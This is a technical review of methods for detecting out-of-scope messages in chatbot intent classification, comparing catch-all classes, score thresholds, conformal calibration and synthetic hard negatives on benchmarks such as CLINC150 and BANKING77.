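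Rasa, whose open-source framework was one of the systems in the HINT3 test, uses a trained out-of-domain class and a separate threshold. *Fallback and Human Handoff*, its guide for version 3.x, has developers create an `out_of_scope` intent with examples such as "What is 2 + 2?" and take most of the examples from real conversations. Another component handles messages on which every intent scores below a threshold, which is 0.7 in the sample settings. The bot tells users whose messages match `out_of_scope` that it can't handle the request, and it asks users whose messages score low to rephrase. Being able to give different replies is a practical advantage of a trained class, because a threshold alone can't distinguish a question about the president from a badly worded request for a balance, and asking someone to rephrase the question about the president wastes their time.

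Other companies describe the class in similar terms. NICE's *Best Practices for CXone Mpower Bot Builder* tells developers to "always include an out-of-scope intent" and to test for supported requests that land in it by mistake. SentiOne's *Detection of undesirable phrases in NLU* comes closest to recommending a generic class, proposing a "virtual" intent that contains general or off-topic statements, particularly for bots with too few intents. Cognigy's *Reject Intent* allows one such intent per conversation flow and warns that it may struggle with complex or varied off-topic messages.

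A fallback intent needn't be a trained class. In Amazon's Lex, developers can't add example messages to the fallback intent, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Lex inserts it based only on score. In an example from AWS, the threshold is 0.80 and the best intent scores 0.70, so Lex puts the fallback intent at the top of the list. Lex can now also pass such messages to a language model before falling back, as AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* describes.

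Two vendors now handle out-of-domain messages by other means. Salesforce's *How to Handle Out-of-Domain Text* describes a classifier for routing support cases that gives a high probability to one of its five labels when a user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. Salesforce offers a separate training algorithm for this problem. Oracle's *Build Your Digital Assistant* says that developers once widely created an `unresolvedIntent` and trained it with their own examples, but that this may no longer be needed now that a digital assistant decides which of several bots should get a message. That is probably true for a company with many bots, but less obviously so for a company with only one, where a router has nothing to choose between.

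Microsoft's *Best practices for conversational language understanding* shows why a None intent may not be enough. In a project with three intents (sports, weather and alarms), the standard training settings assigned "Who built the Eiffel Tower?" to sports with a score of 0.90 and "Do I look good to you today?" to weather with a score of 1.00. No usable threshold catches the second message. Microsoft therefore offers a newer training configuration, still labelled a preview, which moves some probability from the intents to "out of domain". Developers who use it should set the None threshold to 0 and can expect slightly lower scores on in-scope messages. Microsoft advises against it for projects with only two intents or with few examples for each, and highly recommends at least 25 examples per intent.

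### How large the class should be

The best-known official rule for how many out-of-domain examples to include comes from LUIS, Microsoft's older intent classification service. Microsoft's *Intents* told developers to put 10% of all example messages in the None intent, LUIS's out-of-domain class. Elsewhere, the same page recommended one None example for every ten others, or about 9%. It gave off-topic requests such as "Get me a cookie recipe" as examples, and warned that if the None intent was empty, LUIS would force such messages into one of the supported intents.

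The rule was written for LUIS, which Microsoft shut down completely on March 31, 2026. In its current guidance on the None intent, Microsoft gives no figure for the size of the class and only advises avoiding large imbalances between intents. Microsoft will retire the successor service on March 31, 2029, and already directs new projects to the general-purpose models in its Foundry platform.

The 10% rule also conflicts with class-size matching, the rule in the ShufText experiment. With $K$ equally sized intents, matching gives the catch-all $1/(K+1)$ of the training data, which equals 10% only when $K = 9$. BANKING77 has 77 intents with about 130 training messages each, so matching calls for about 130 generic examples and LUIS's rule for about 1,000, with little evidence for either number.

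Google Cloud recommends adding out-of-scope phrases but warns that a very large number of them, such as 10,000, harms the matching of normal intents. Google asks for at least 10 to 20 phrases per intent, so in a bot with 20 intents and 20 phrases for each, 10,000 out-of-scope phrases would outnumber the normal ones by 25 to one. ServiceNow, whose software includes a feature for marking messages as irrelevant, seems to set stricter limits. A July 2025 reply in ServiceNow Community's *NLU Model not Shown in Drop Down List for Irrelevance Detection* gives a maximum of 200 irrelevant messages per model, and never more than the number of normal ones. Because this is a forum answer, it may not match the current product exactly.

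Too many generic examples can make a bot reject in-scope requests. A classifier learns how common each label is as well as what its messages look like. Where generic and in-scope text are hard to tell apart, ten times as many generic examples make the catch-all about ten times as likely relative to the intents, which is equivalent to adding $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to its score. The toy bot's intent scores for "What is my bank balance?" were 4, 1 and 0. With a catch-all score of 2.5, "check balance" has a probability of 0.77. Raising the catch-all score to 4.8 gives the catch-all a probability of 0.68, so the customer gets an apology instead of a balance. A well-trained encoder would separate such a plain question from encyclopedia text, so the risk is mainly to short, vague or misspelt requests.

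### One reply for everything off-topic

Even a catch-all that works perfectly sends every message it catches to the same fallback. Agrawal, Suri and Menon (2019), in *A Trustworthy, Responsible and Interpretable System to Handle Chit Chat*, argue that repeated "I don't know" replies exasperate users. Working at Microsoft, they built a system for small talk, such as questions about a bot's favourite food, that gives the most common kinds their own intents. They automatically grouped similar queries from chat logs, and a team of writers reviewed the 300 most useful groups and kept 79 as specific intents with prepared replies. Another 20 broader intents, such as asking for the bot's opinion of something, cover part of the rest.

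Despite considerable effort, the categories were still blurred. Four human judges agreed on the intent of a small-talk query only 77% of the time. A developer with a banking bot probably won't want to go that far, but a few separate labels for frequent requests take little work. Rasa and the NICE CXone manual both suggest such labels for requests that the bot can't yet handle, such as a question about applying for a job.

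## The case for rejecting messages by score, without an extra class

Rejecting messages by score needs, at least in principle, only the examples that developers already have for the supported intents, whereas a catch-all class also needs examples of messages that the bot doesn't support. The system computes a score for how well a message fits the supported intents and treats the message as out-of-scope if the fit is too poor.

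Cavalin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Out-of-Scope Detection in Intent Classification*, argue for this approach on practical grounds. Intent classifiers are usually built by domain experts who aren't machine learning specialists, and collecting out-of-scope messages is an extra burden for them. These messages are also so unpredictable that a representative set is very difficult to collect.

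Shen and colleagues make the second point more strongly. They argue that language allows endless combinations of words, while the supported intents form a finite list. Any sample of out-of-scope messages a developer picks is therefore partly arbitrary, and a classifier trained on it may not recognise other such messages. The encyclopedia sentences in the ShufText experiment carry this risk. Although no sample can be complete, an incomplete one may still help a classifier that has otherwise seen no out-of-scope messages.

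### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability the classifier assigns to its top intent. Developers can raise or lower the rejection threshold without retraining the classifier.

This score is 0.91 both for a message with raw scores of (6, 3, 3) and for one with (1, −2, −2), so no threshold can accept the strong match and reject the weak one. Some systems use entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the intents. Entropy is calculated from the same probabilities, so it can't separate these two messages either.

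Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score, which uses the raw scores directly:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i/T}$$

$T$ is a constant called the temperature. With $T = 1$, the negative energy is the log-sum-exp $L$ that appeared in the formula for the catch-all class. It is 6.09 for the strong message and 1.09 for the weak one, so a threshold of 3 separates them easily. The link to softmax is

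$$\log p_{\text{top}} = z_{\text{top}} - L = z_{\text{top}} + E(x)$$

For the strong message this is 6 − 6.09 = −0.09, and for the weak one it is 1 − 1.09 = −0.09. Softmax subtracts the overall level from the top score, which removes the difference between the messages.

The training loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so it isn't obvious that their level should be informative. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises it indirectly. For example, if the balance question has scores of (4, 1, 0), one update of the kind described earlier changes them to about (4.06, 0.95, −0.02). Their average stays the same, but $L$ rises from 4.07 to 4.12 because it depends mostly on the highest score. Many such updates give in-scope messages a high level. No update lowers the level of a football question, so only a test can show whether it ends up lower than theirs.

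Liu and colleagues compared softmax and energy scores on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using six collections of unrelated images. Average FPR95 improved from 51% with softmax to 33% with energy, but AUROC hardly changed, at 90.9% and 91.9%.

The evidence for text is less clear. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) repeats the derivation for intent classifiers. The derivation proves only that the two scores differ, though the paper presents it as proof that energy outperforms softmax. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared the two scores on the language model Llama 2, using CLINC150's banking intents as the supported ones. Catching 95% of the out-of-scope messages would have meant rejecting 50% of the supported requests with softmax and 56% with energy.

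### Distances and boundaries

Other scores use the encoder's vectors and skip the final layer. The developer averages the vectors of each intent's training messages to get a centroid, then measures the distance from a new message's vector to the nearest centroid. An off-topic message may be far from every centroid but still clearly on one intent's side of the boundaries between intents. Softmax then gives that intent a high probability, but the distance shows the poor fit.

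The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much messages normally vary in each direction:

$$d(h) = \min_k \sqrt{(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_k)}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of intent $k$ and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Suppose each vector has two numbers, with variances of 4 and 0.25. A message 2 units from the centre has a distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 4 if it lies in the second.

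Shen and colleagues compared these scores on CLINC150, using only in-scope data for training and validation. The table shows the FPR95 for each score, where lower is better. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with more pre-training.

| Score | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 22% | 22% |
| Entropy | 18% | 15% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer | 13% | 12% |
| Mahalanobis distance, several layers | 10% | 10% |

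They also changed the final layer to divide all the raw scores by an extra learned number, and computed the probabilities from the scores before this division. This reduced the 22% for BERT's top probability to 13%, again without out-of-scope training data.

A single distance threshold doesn't account for customers phrasing some requests in many more ways than others. Zhang, Xu and Lin therefore gave each intent its own boundary, a ball around the centre with a learned radius. A message outside every ball is out-of-scope, and any other message gets the intent with the nearest centre. The training loss for a message is $|d_i - \Delta|$, where $d_i$ is its distance from the centre of its own intent and $\Delta$ is that intent's radius. Messages outside the ball increase the radius during training, and messages inside decrease it.

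This loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is the median distance, which leaves about half of the intent's training messages outside the radius, a consequence that Zhang, Xu and Lin don't discuss. If five messages are at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best radius is 3. In practice, most test messages must be inside it, because the average F1 for known intents on BANKING77 reached 86 in the 75% setting, and an intent with a recall of one half can't have an F1 above 67. But the loss alone doesn't guarantee that a supported request will be accepted.

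This method's large lead over a softmax threshold may also be overstated, because the threshold was fixed at 0.5. That is probably too low for a fine-tuned BERT, which is often far more confident than that even on shuffled sentences.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose a developer is willing to reject 5% of in-scope messages and keeps 199 in-scope messages out of training. The developer computes the energy or distance of each of the 199, sorts the values from best fit to worst, and uses the 190th as the threshold. The bot then rejects every message that fits worse than the threshold.

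With $n$ messages set aside and an allowed rejection rate of $\varepsilon$, the threshold is the value at position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, which here is 200 × 0.95 = 190. The rule comes from conformal prediction, a framework that V. Vovk developed in the late 1990s, and *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (2024) gives it in this form. Ignoring ties, a new in-scope message is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The bot rejects it only if it takes one of the last ten, which has a 5% chance of happening.

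This reasoning assumes that the messages are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. In practice, the 199 messages must be of the same kind as those the bot will receive later.

The guarantee covers the average over all supported requests, so a 5% limit would still allow the bot to reject every message for an intent that makes up 3% of traffic. A separate threshold for each intent would solve this, but at 5% it requires at least 19 set-aside messages per intent, and the HINT3 bots average only 8 to 21 training messages per intent. The guarantee also covers only wrong rejections. The calculation uses no out-of-scope messages, so it can't be used to estimate how many of them the bot will catch.

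Developers can also use this kind of calibration to have the bot ask a question instead of rejecting a message. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst and Altmeyer, 2024) describes how to turn a classifier's scores into a short list of intents that contains the right one at a chosen confidence level. The bot then asks the user to pick from the list. Den Hengst and Altmeyer tested this method on seven datasets and extended it to detect out-of-scope messages.

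Many researchers choose the threshold with the help of out-of-scope examples. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues trained their classifiers without any, but then picked the threshold that gave the highest sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall on a development set containing them. The result depended heavily on which examples they used. With five training messages per intent on BANKING77, RoBERTa's in-scope accuracy was 62% when they tuned against out-of-domain messages and 43% when they tuned against unseen intents. (They chose some training settings in the same step, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.)

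A developer who tunes this way needs out-of-scope messages that resemble real traffic, although score-based methods are supposed to work without them. Choosing one number takes fewer examples than training a class, but the selection bias that Shen and colleagues warn about remains.

Rejecting messages by score can still require out-of-scope data, though less obviously. Cavalin and colleagues give each intent a vector based on the words in its training messages, then score a message by its similarity to the closest vector. Their main measure is the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are closest. Finding that threshold requires labelled out-of-scope messages. On data from a Brazilian financial institution's chatbot, with 85 of 285 intents hidden, their method reduced this rate from 25.7% to 19.2% with an LSTM encoder, and from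 24.6% to 22.2% with BERT.

In *DROID*, Rashwan and colleagues calibrate the threshold on in-scope messages only, but they also train a reject class on open-domain text and on artificial examples made by mixing the vectors of different intents. Liu and colleagues got their best results after further training on unrelated images, which reduced the average FPR95 from 33% to 3%.

### Two boundaries per intent

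Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, put a separate gate in front of the intent classifier. The gate uses MiniLM, an encoder with only 22 million parameters, without fine-tuning it, to turn each message into 384 numbers.

Because customers may express the same request in very different words, the method splits each intent's training messages into two clusters. Each cluster has its own centre and a radius of

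$$r = \mu + \lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its messages' distances from the centre. If the distances average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a radius of 11 and $\lambda = 1$ gives 12. The gate divides a message's distance from each centre by that cluster's radius, and accepts the message if any result is 1 or less. Small language models with 135 million parameters then choose the domain and the intent.

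The table compares this system with DA-ADB, which *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection* (2022) developed from Zhang, Xu and Lin's method. In the "without gate" column, the model that picks the domain also does the rejecting.

| Test set, share of intents known | Out-of-scope F1: DA-ADB | Out-of-scope F1: with gate | Out-of-scope F1: without gate | Known-intent F1: DA-ADB | Known-intent F1: with gate |
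|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 25% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| CLINC150, 75% | 86.0 | 87.1 | 66.5 | 88.4 | 66.3 |
| BANKING77, 25% | 86.6 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 73.1 | 75.8 |
| BANKING77, 75% | 69.4 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 85.9 | 70.3 |

The gate gave the best out-of-scope F1 in every setting, but its lead on CLINC150 is small. The gains on BANKING77 are larger, but most of them remain without the gate, so the boundaries can't be the main reason.

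Xu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on known intents to the small models that follow the gate. The BANKING77 results support this explanation. In the 75% setting, about a quarter of the test messages should be out-of-scope, so an F1 of 86.5 means the system wrongly rejected at most about 10% of supported requests. Overall accuracy was 77.8%, so most of the errors must be supported requests that were assigned the wrong intent. A better classifier behind the same gate would probably fix many of these.

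The method still needs some out-of-scope data. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for CLINC150 and to 1 for the other datasets, and they used out-of-scope samples in the validation set to help choose it. They say this doesn't matter because the samples have a different distribution from the test messages. That may address the suspicion that they tuned on the test data, but a developer with a new bot would still have to find such samples.

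### Conformal rejection for language-model services

The SCOPE method of Li and colleagues rejects unsupported messages before a large language model starts to write a reply, which saves computation. The language model stays unchanged. Each of its layers produces a vector for the last token (a word or part of a word) of the message. For each layer, a small linear classifier learns to separate in-scope messages from a development sample of out-of-scope ones, and the system keeps the layer whose classifier separates them best. This check added about 0.2 milliseconds to the 9.6 milliseconds the model took to process a message.

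The conformal rule sets the threshold using only in-scope messages. Li and colleagues show that the probability of rejecting an in-scope message is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the number of calibration messages. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and 199 messages, the limit is 5.5%. The proof assumes that calibration messages and future in-scope traffic are exchangeable. However, the method still needs an out-of-scope sample for the classifier and the choice of layer.

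The tests below used $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and compared the linear classifier with the Mahalanobis distance, both on the same layer.

| Supported messages | Messages tested | Rejected by linear classifier | Rejected by Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 travel | CLINC150 banking | 94% | 92% |
| 38 BANKING77 intents | The other 39 BANKING77 intents | 4% | 18% |
| The same 38 intents | Reworded supported requests | 13% | 100% |
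| SST-2 film reviews | More SST-2 film reviews | 6% | 5% |

The guarantee worked as intended in the last row, where the gate rejected about 5% of ordinary in-scope text. The first row shows that the gate can easily tell one domain from another. On unseen banking intents, though, the linear classifier rejected only 4% of messages, no more than it would if every message were supported. Its AUROC there was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 for the same method on BANKING77 but don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the out-of-scope training messages in the test with the higher AUROC came from the same intents as the test messages.

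The assumption fails in the third row. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite 500 BANKING77 messages without changing what the customer wanted, and the gate, using the Mahalanobis distance, rejected all of them. The guarantee didn't cover the rewritten messages, because they weren't exchangeable with the calibration messages. Real customers also write differently from developers and crowd workers, so a bot calibrated on messages from its own developers could reject many more than 5% of genuine requests.

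A score that ranks messages well doesn't always give a useful threshold either. In one test, the supported text was newsgroup posts and the unsupported text was sentence pairs from another dataset. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84, yet the gate rejected none of the unsupported text.

SCOPE also monitors the rejections over time. With an allowed rate of about 5% and the default settings, each rejection multiplies a running total by about 6 and each acceptance multiplies it by about 0.74. If the total reaches 100, the system reports that it is rejecting more messages than in-scope traffic would explain. The chance of a false report is at most 1%, however often someone checks. A report could mean that more out-of-scope messages are arriving or that customers have started to phrase supported requests differently, so a person would have to read some of the rejected messages.

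### Overconfidence on messages that share keywords

A threshold works only if unsupported messages score lower than supported ones, and unsupported messages that use an intent's keywords often don't score lower. The word-counting classifier that adds 4 points for "balance" gives "What is my bank balance?" and "What about my mental balance?" the same scores, (4, 0, 0). Both messages therefore have a top probability of 0.96 and a negative energy of 4.04. No score computed from these three numbers can separate the two messages, so any threshold that accepts the first also accepts the second.

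HINT3's platforms made similar errors on real messages when they matched questions about deliveries during a lockdown to the pincode intent. Such errors don't depend only on shared words. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues hid the words "like", "credit" and "score" in a request to improve a credit score, an intent their classifier was not trained on. The classifier still assigned the request to the intent for changing a credit limit, with a probability of 0.86. It was also more confident about unseen intents when trained on all the in-scope examples than when trained on five per intent.

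Distance scores are more likely to reject the mental balance question, because the encoder may place it far from questions about bank accounts even if the final layer doesn't use the difference. An encoder without fine-tuning, like the one in Xu and colleagues' gate, might do best here, since it hasn't been trained to group messages by the word "balance". Nobody has tested this on a proper set of out-of-domain messages that share keywords with in-domain ones.

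A generic class has much the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer one. The toy bot with a generic class still answered the mental balance question by offering to look up an account.

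## The case for training on examples close to the known intents

A catch-all class affects the classifier only through its training examples. If these are encyclopedia sentences far from every intent, the boundary between the intents and the catch-all can run almost anywhere in the gap and still separate the training data perfectly. Unsupported requests about the bot's own business fall in the part of the gap nearest the intents, so the classifier may well assign them to an intent. Some researchers therefore train on hard negatives, which are out-of-domain examples very similar to the supported requests, so that the boundary fits closely around the intents.

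### Testing the idea on a plane

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, illustrated the argument with two small classes of points in a square of 100 by 100 units. They added 100 out-of-scope points and trained a network to spread its probability evenly on them. When these points came from the whole square, the network remained confident about empty regions near the classes. When they came from a central square of 40 by 40 units, and so were six times as dense, it was confident only about the classes. Enough points from the whole square would probably work too, but the space of real inputs is too large to fill this way.

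Lee and colleagues expected training on nearby points to affect how a classifier treats distant ones too. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that this depends on how the network is trained. They placed outliers (artificial out-of-scope examples) close around two classes and tested on points from a much wider area. A network trained to spread its probability evenly on the outliers became very confident about many distant points, while a network with a reject class assigned the distant points to that class.

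This supports adding a catch-all class if the outliers completely surround the intents. Vernekar and colleagues trained a second network to generate such outliers, but they covered only part of the boundary even in two dimensions, far fewer than the 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors.

### Mixing two messages

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, make hard negatives from the in-scope training messages. They take the BERT vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ of two messages with different intents and compute

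$$h = \theta h_1 + (1-\theta)h_2$$

where $\theta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. They label the result, a mixture, as out-of-scope. A mixture has no text, only a vector, so new ones cost almost nothing to make during training. For each in-scope message, the training data contain about four mixtures and one open-domain sentence from a pool of half a million. These sentences come from a question-answering dataset (SQuAD 2.0) and two collections of reviews (Yelp and IMDB).

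The classifier has two hidden layers, so the catch-all's region can bend around an intent, which a single linear layer doesn't allow.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, "check balance" is centred on (0, 0) and "lost card" on (8, 0), and each intent's messages lie within 1 unit of its centre. An unsupported card question at (3, 0) belongs to neither intent but is nearer to "check balance". Training on generic sentences at around (30, 30) doesn't teach the classifier to reject this question. Mixing the two centres, with a weight of $\theta = 0.375$ on "lost card", produces an out-of-scope training example at exactly (3, 0).

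Some mixtures have the wrong label. A mixture of the two centres falls within 1 unit of one of them whenever $\theta$ is below 1/8 or above 7/8, which is a quarter of the time. If "transfer" is centred on (4, 0.5), about 22% of the mixtures also land inside "transfer", because the midpoint of the other two intents, (4, 0), is only 0.5 units from its centre. The classifier then learns to reject vectors that belong to real transfer requests.

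This can happen only when the third intent lies near the line between the other two. If all the intents were a distance $d$ apart, the midpoint of any two would be $0.5d$ from both and $0.87d$ from every other intent. A 768-dimensional space has plenty of room for this, although closely related intents, like many in BANKING77, will sit closer together.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed and mostly comes from other tasks. *GenLabel* (2022) calls the problem manifold intrusion and reports that leaving out the mixtures that cause it improved accuracy on a range of ordinary datasets. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023), which covers images, suggests that real data occupy so little of the space that mixtures probably land in empty regions.

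In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an adaptor that lets a language model turn mixed vectors back into sentences. In an example from the TREC questions, an even mixture of "What is the Milky Way?" (a description) and "What year was Mercury discovered?" (a number) became "What is the name of this planet?", which belongs to a third type. The example shows that mixing two types can produce a question of another type, but it can't show how common this is for chatbots. The language model always writes a fluent sentence, even for a vector in an empty region, and nearly every question fits one of TREC's six types.

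Mixtures also leave a gap that adding more of them can't fill, because they always lie between intents. None could land at (−5, 0), for example, on the far side of "check balance". Open-domain sentences may cover some of that space, which is a good reason to use both.

### Results with hidden intents

Zhan and colleagues tested their method under the held-out-intent protocol, averaging ten runs. On CLINC150, the test set also included all 1,200 of the dataset's own out-of-scope queries, and the strongest baseline was an ordinary softmax classifier combined with a standard outlier detection algorithm. They didn't test the per-intent boundaries of Zhang, Xu and Lin, which were then very new, but *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) later did. The table gives overall accuracy, counting a correct rejection as a success, and includes the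 score of a bot that rejects every message.

| Test set, share of intents known | Reject everything | Best rival in Zhan and colleagues' tests | Per-intent boundaries | Mixtures and open-domain sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 25% | 80% | 76.5% | 87.6% | 88.4% |
| CLINC150, 75% | 41% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.1% |
| BANKING77, 25% | 75% | 57.9% | 78.9% | 74.1% |
| BANKING77, 75% | 25% | 78.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

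The 12-point lead in accuracy on CLINC150 with 25% of intents known looks much less impressive next to the first and third columns. The rival did worse than a bot that rejects everything, and the boundaries, which need no outliers, came within a point of Zhan and colleagues' method. On BANKING77, the boundaries were ahead of it in the 25% setting. But accuracy is a poor measure when four fifths of the messages are unknown. Macro-F1 over all classes on CLINC150 was 80.7 for Zhan and colleagues' method and 67.7 for the rival, while the bot that rejects everything would score about 2.

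The more interesting result is their ablation, which removes one kind of outlier at a time. These are the accuracies on CLINC150:

| Share of intents known | No outliers | Open-domain sentences only | Mixtures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19.8% | 37.6% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| 50% | 38.8% | 48.6% | 83.1% | 88.3% |
| 75% | 57.4% | 69.6% | 84.2% | 88.1% |

Mixtures do far better than open-domain sentences in every setting. They also give a higher F1 on the unknown class, 87.8 against 36.9 with 25% of intents known and 80.4 against 48.3 with 75%. In the 25% setting, the classifier caught only about 23% of the unknown messages with open-domain sentences alone. Adding these sentences to mixtures still gains 4 to 6 points, as one would expect if mixtures cover only the space between intents.

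However, the test set suits mixtures, because in the 25% setting 3,360 of the 4,560 unknown messages come from hidden intents, which resemble the known ones in style and often in topic. Zhan and colleagues don't report results for the hidden intents separately from those for CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries, so the ablation can't show which kind of outlier better trains a classifier to catch a question about football.

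Feng and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing Out-Of-Domain Utterance Detection with Data Augmentation Based on Word Embeddings*, tested only on unrelated sentences, and their results favour varied out-of-domain training sentences. They drew many random samples of 300 to 1,000 out-of-domain sentences and trained a small classifier on each. Classifiers trained on samples whose words were more spread out in meaning let fewer unrelated sentences through, for example 14.4% against 17.0% on programming questions. The gains were small, between 0.6 and 2.6 points on four datasets, but they suggest that a training sentence's distance from the intents isn't the only thing that matters.

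The source of the open-domain sentences made little difference once the training data included mixtures. Zhan and colleagues tried BANKING77's messages and a set of programming questions in place of the usual pool, and accuracy on CLINC150 changed by at most about a point. The small change is surprising for BANKING77, because CLINC150 has its own banking intents, so some of the "out-of-scope" messages must have been ordinary requests for those intents.

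Lang and colleagues repeated the comparison with per-intent boundaries added to the classifier. With 25% of intents known, accuracy on CLINC150 was 87.6% with boundaries alone, 89.8% with boundaries and mixtures, and 45.6% with boundaries and open-domain sentences. On BANKING77, the figures were 78.9%, 79.4% and 29.9%. Adding open-domain sentences apparently reduced accuracy sharply. Lang and colleagues don't explain this, and it may be partly due to how they combined the sentences with the boundaries. Over three datasets, adding mixtures to the boundaries changed accuracy by between −3 and +3 points, and usually improved it by one or two.

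### Mixtures that belong to a known intent

Too many mixtures can lower accuracy. In a test on BANKING77, Zhan and colleagues increased the number of mixtures while keeping 100 in-scope messages and 100 open-domain sentences in each training batch. Accuracy was stable over a wide range but dropped sharply at 5,000 mixtures (the default is 400). They suspect that some mixtures fell inside known intents. The drop could also be due to class imbalance, as with an oversized generic class.

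Lang and colleagues plotted the mixtures for BANKING77 and found some inside the clusters of known intents, although a two-dimensional plot of 768 dimensions distorts distances. To address this, they give each outlier a soft label, split between out-of-scope and the intents of nearby examples. The original out-of-scope label makes up 11% of the new label, and the labels of the outlier's neighbours, weighted by similarity, make up the other 89%. If "check balance" messages hold 60% of the neighbours' weight and other outliers hold 40%, the new label is 0.53 for "check balance" and 0.47 for out-of-scope. Training then adjusts these labels slightly, using a second classifier's predictions.

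With 25% of intents known, this raised accuracy with mixtures from 79.4% to 87.4% on BANKING77 and from 89.8% to 92.7% on CLINC150. When Lang and colleagues left out the neighbours on CLINC150, accuracy was still 91.7%, so most of the improvement there came from other changes, probably including an extra loss that pulls together messages with the same intent.

### Adding a threshold

The DROID system of Rashwan and colleagues trains on mixtures and open-domain questions, usually 500 of each per pass through the data. It rejects a message if the catch-all class has the highest probability or if the top probability is below a threshold of 0.7. Two frozen encoders produce the vectors, one for general text and one adapted to the chatbot's domain. Only the small network on top of them is trained on the labels.

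With 25% of BANKING77's intents known, its F1 was 85.0 on known intents and 96.6 on unknown messages, compared with 70.9 and 85.1 for Zhang, Xu and Lin's boundaries and 67.7 and 82.7 for a rerun of Zhan and colleagues' method. But the comparison may be unfair. Rashwan and colleagues added CLINC150's 1,200 out-of-scope queries to every test set, and most of these are easy to tell from banking requests. With 75% of intents known, the extra queries would make up about 60% of the unknown messages and should have raised the rivals' scores considerably. Yet Rashwan and colleagues' figures for the boundaries almost match those Lang and colleagues got without them, so the rivals' figures probably come from the harder test, which leaves out the extra queries.

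It is also unclear how Rashwan and colleagues chose the threshold. They write that they used only in-scope messages, but they also describe a validation set that contains 221 open-domain sentences and a search for the value that best separated known from unknown messages.

Their ablation raised the number of outliers from 10 mixtures and 10 unrelated texts to 1,000 of each, and the gains levelled off at a few hundred. On CLINC150 and BANKING77, F1 on unknown messages was typically between 95 and 98 even with few outliers. They conclude that mixtures often help more than large amounts of unrelated text, but the ablation increased both together, so it can't separate their effects.

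The right number of outliers also depends on how many in-scope messages there are. With all of BANKING77's training data and 75% of intents known, going from 100 to 500 outliers of each kind raised F1 from 88.0 to 90.1 on known intents and from 86.3 to 90.5 on unknown messages. Many real bots have no more than about 22 messages per intent, which is a fifth of BANKING77's training data. With that much data, the same increase in outliers lowered F1 on known intents in all three settings, by 6.5 points in the worst case.

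### Replacing words and generating messages

Earlier methods tried to produce hard negatives as text. In *OutFlip*, Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021) start with an in-scope message and replace the word that contributes most to its intent's score with an unrelated word, chosen so that the classifier still predicts the same intent. They label the new message as out-of-scope. In a banking bot, "Where is my card?" might become "Where is my violin?" They then retrain the classifier and repeat the process, for three rounds in total.

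The method helped most when few intents were known. On SNIPS, with 25% known, it raised the macro-F1 of a plain softmax threshold from 34 to 78. On a Korean dataset with 75% known, it lowered the score from 90 to 87. Choi and colleagues suggest that the cause was the quality of the Korean word vectors, which got 51% on a word-analogy test, compared with 83% for the English ones.

OutFlip is unlikely to help with "What about my mental balance?" and could make the problem worse. It removes the keyword and keeps the rest of the sentence, which teaches the classifier to rely even more on the keyword.

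Edited messages may also still be valid requests. Lang and colleagues followed a related method to replace phrases in in-scope messages, and crowd workers who checked 1,000 of the results found that up to 39% still expressed a known intent. Even so, training on such messages worked about as well as training on mixtures, and both reached 89.8% accuracy on CLINC150 in the 25% setting.

*Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Zheng, Chen and Huang, 2019) describes a way to generate whole messages. One network learns to compress in-scope messages into short codes and rebuild them, and a second learns to invent codes that resemble those of real messages. A third network classifies the rebuilt messages, and its feedback steers the second towards messages that resemble in-scope ones but fit no particular intent. The intent classifier then learns to spread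 its probability evenly across the intents for these messages, and the system uses a threshold to reject out-of-domain messages.

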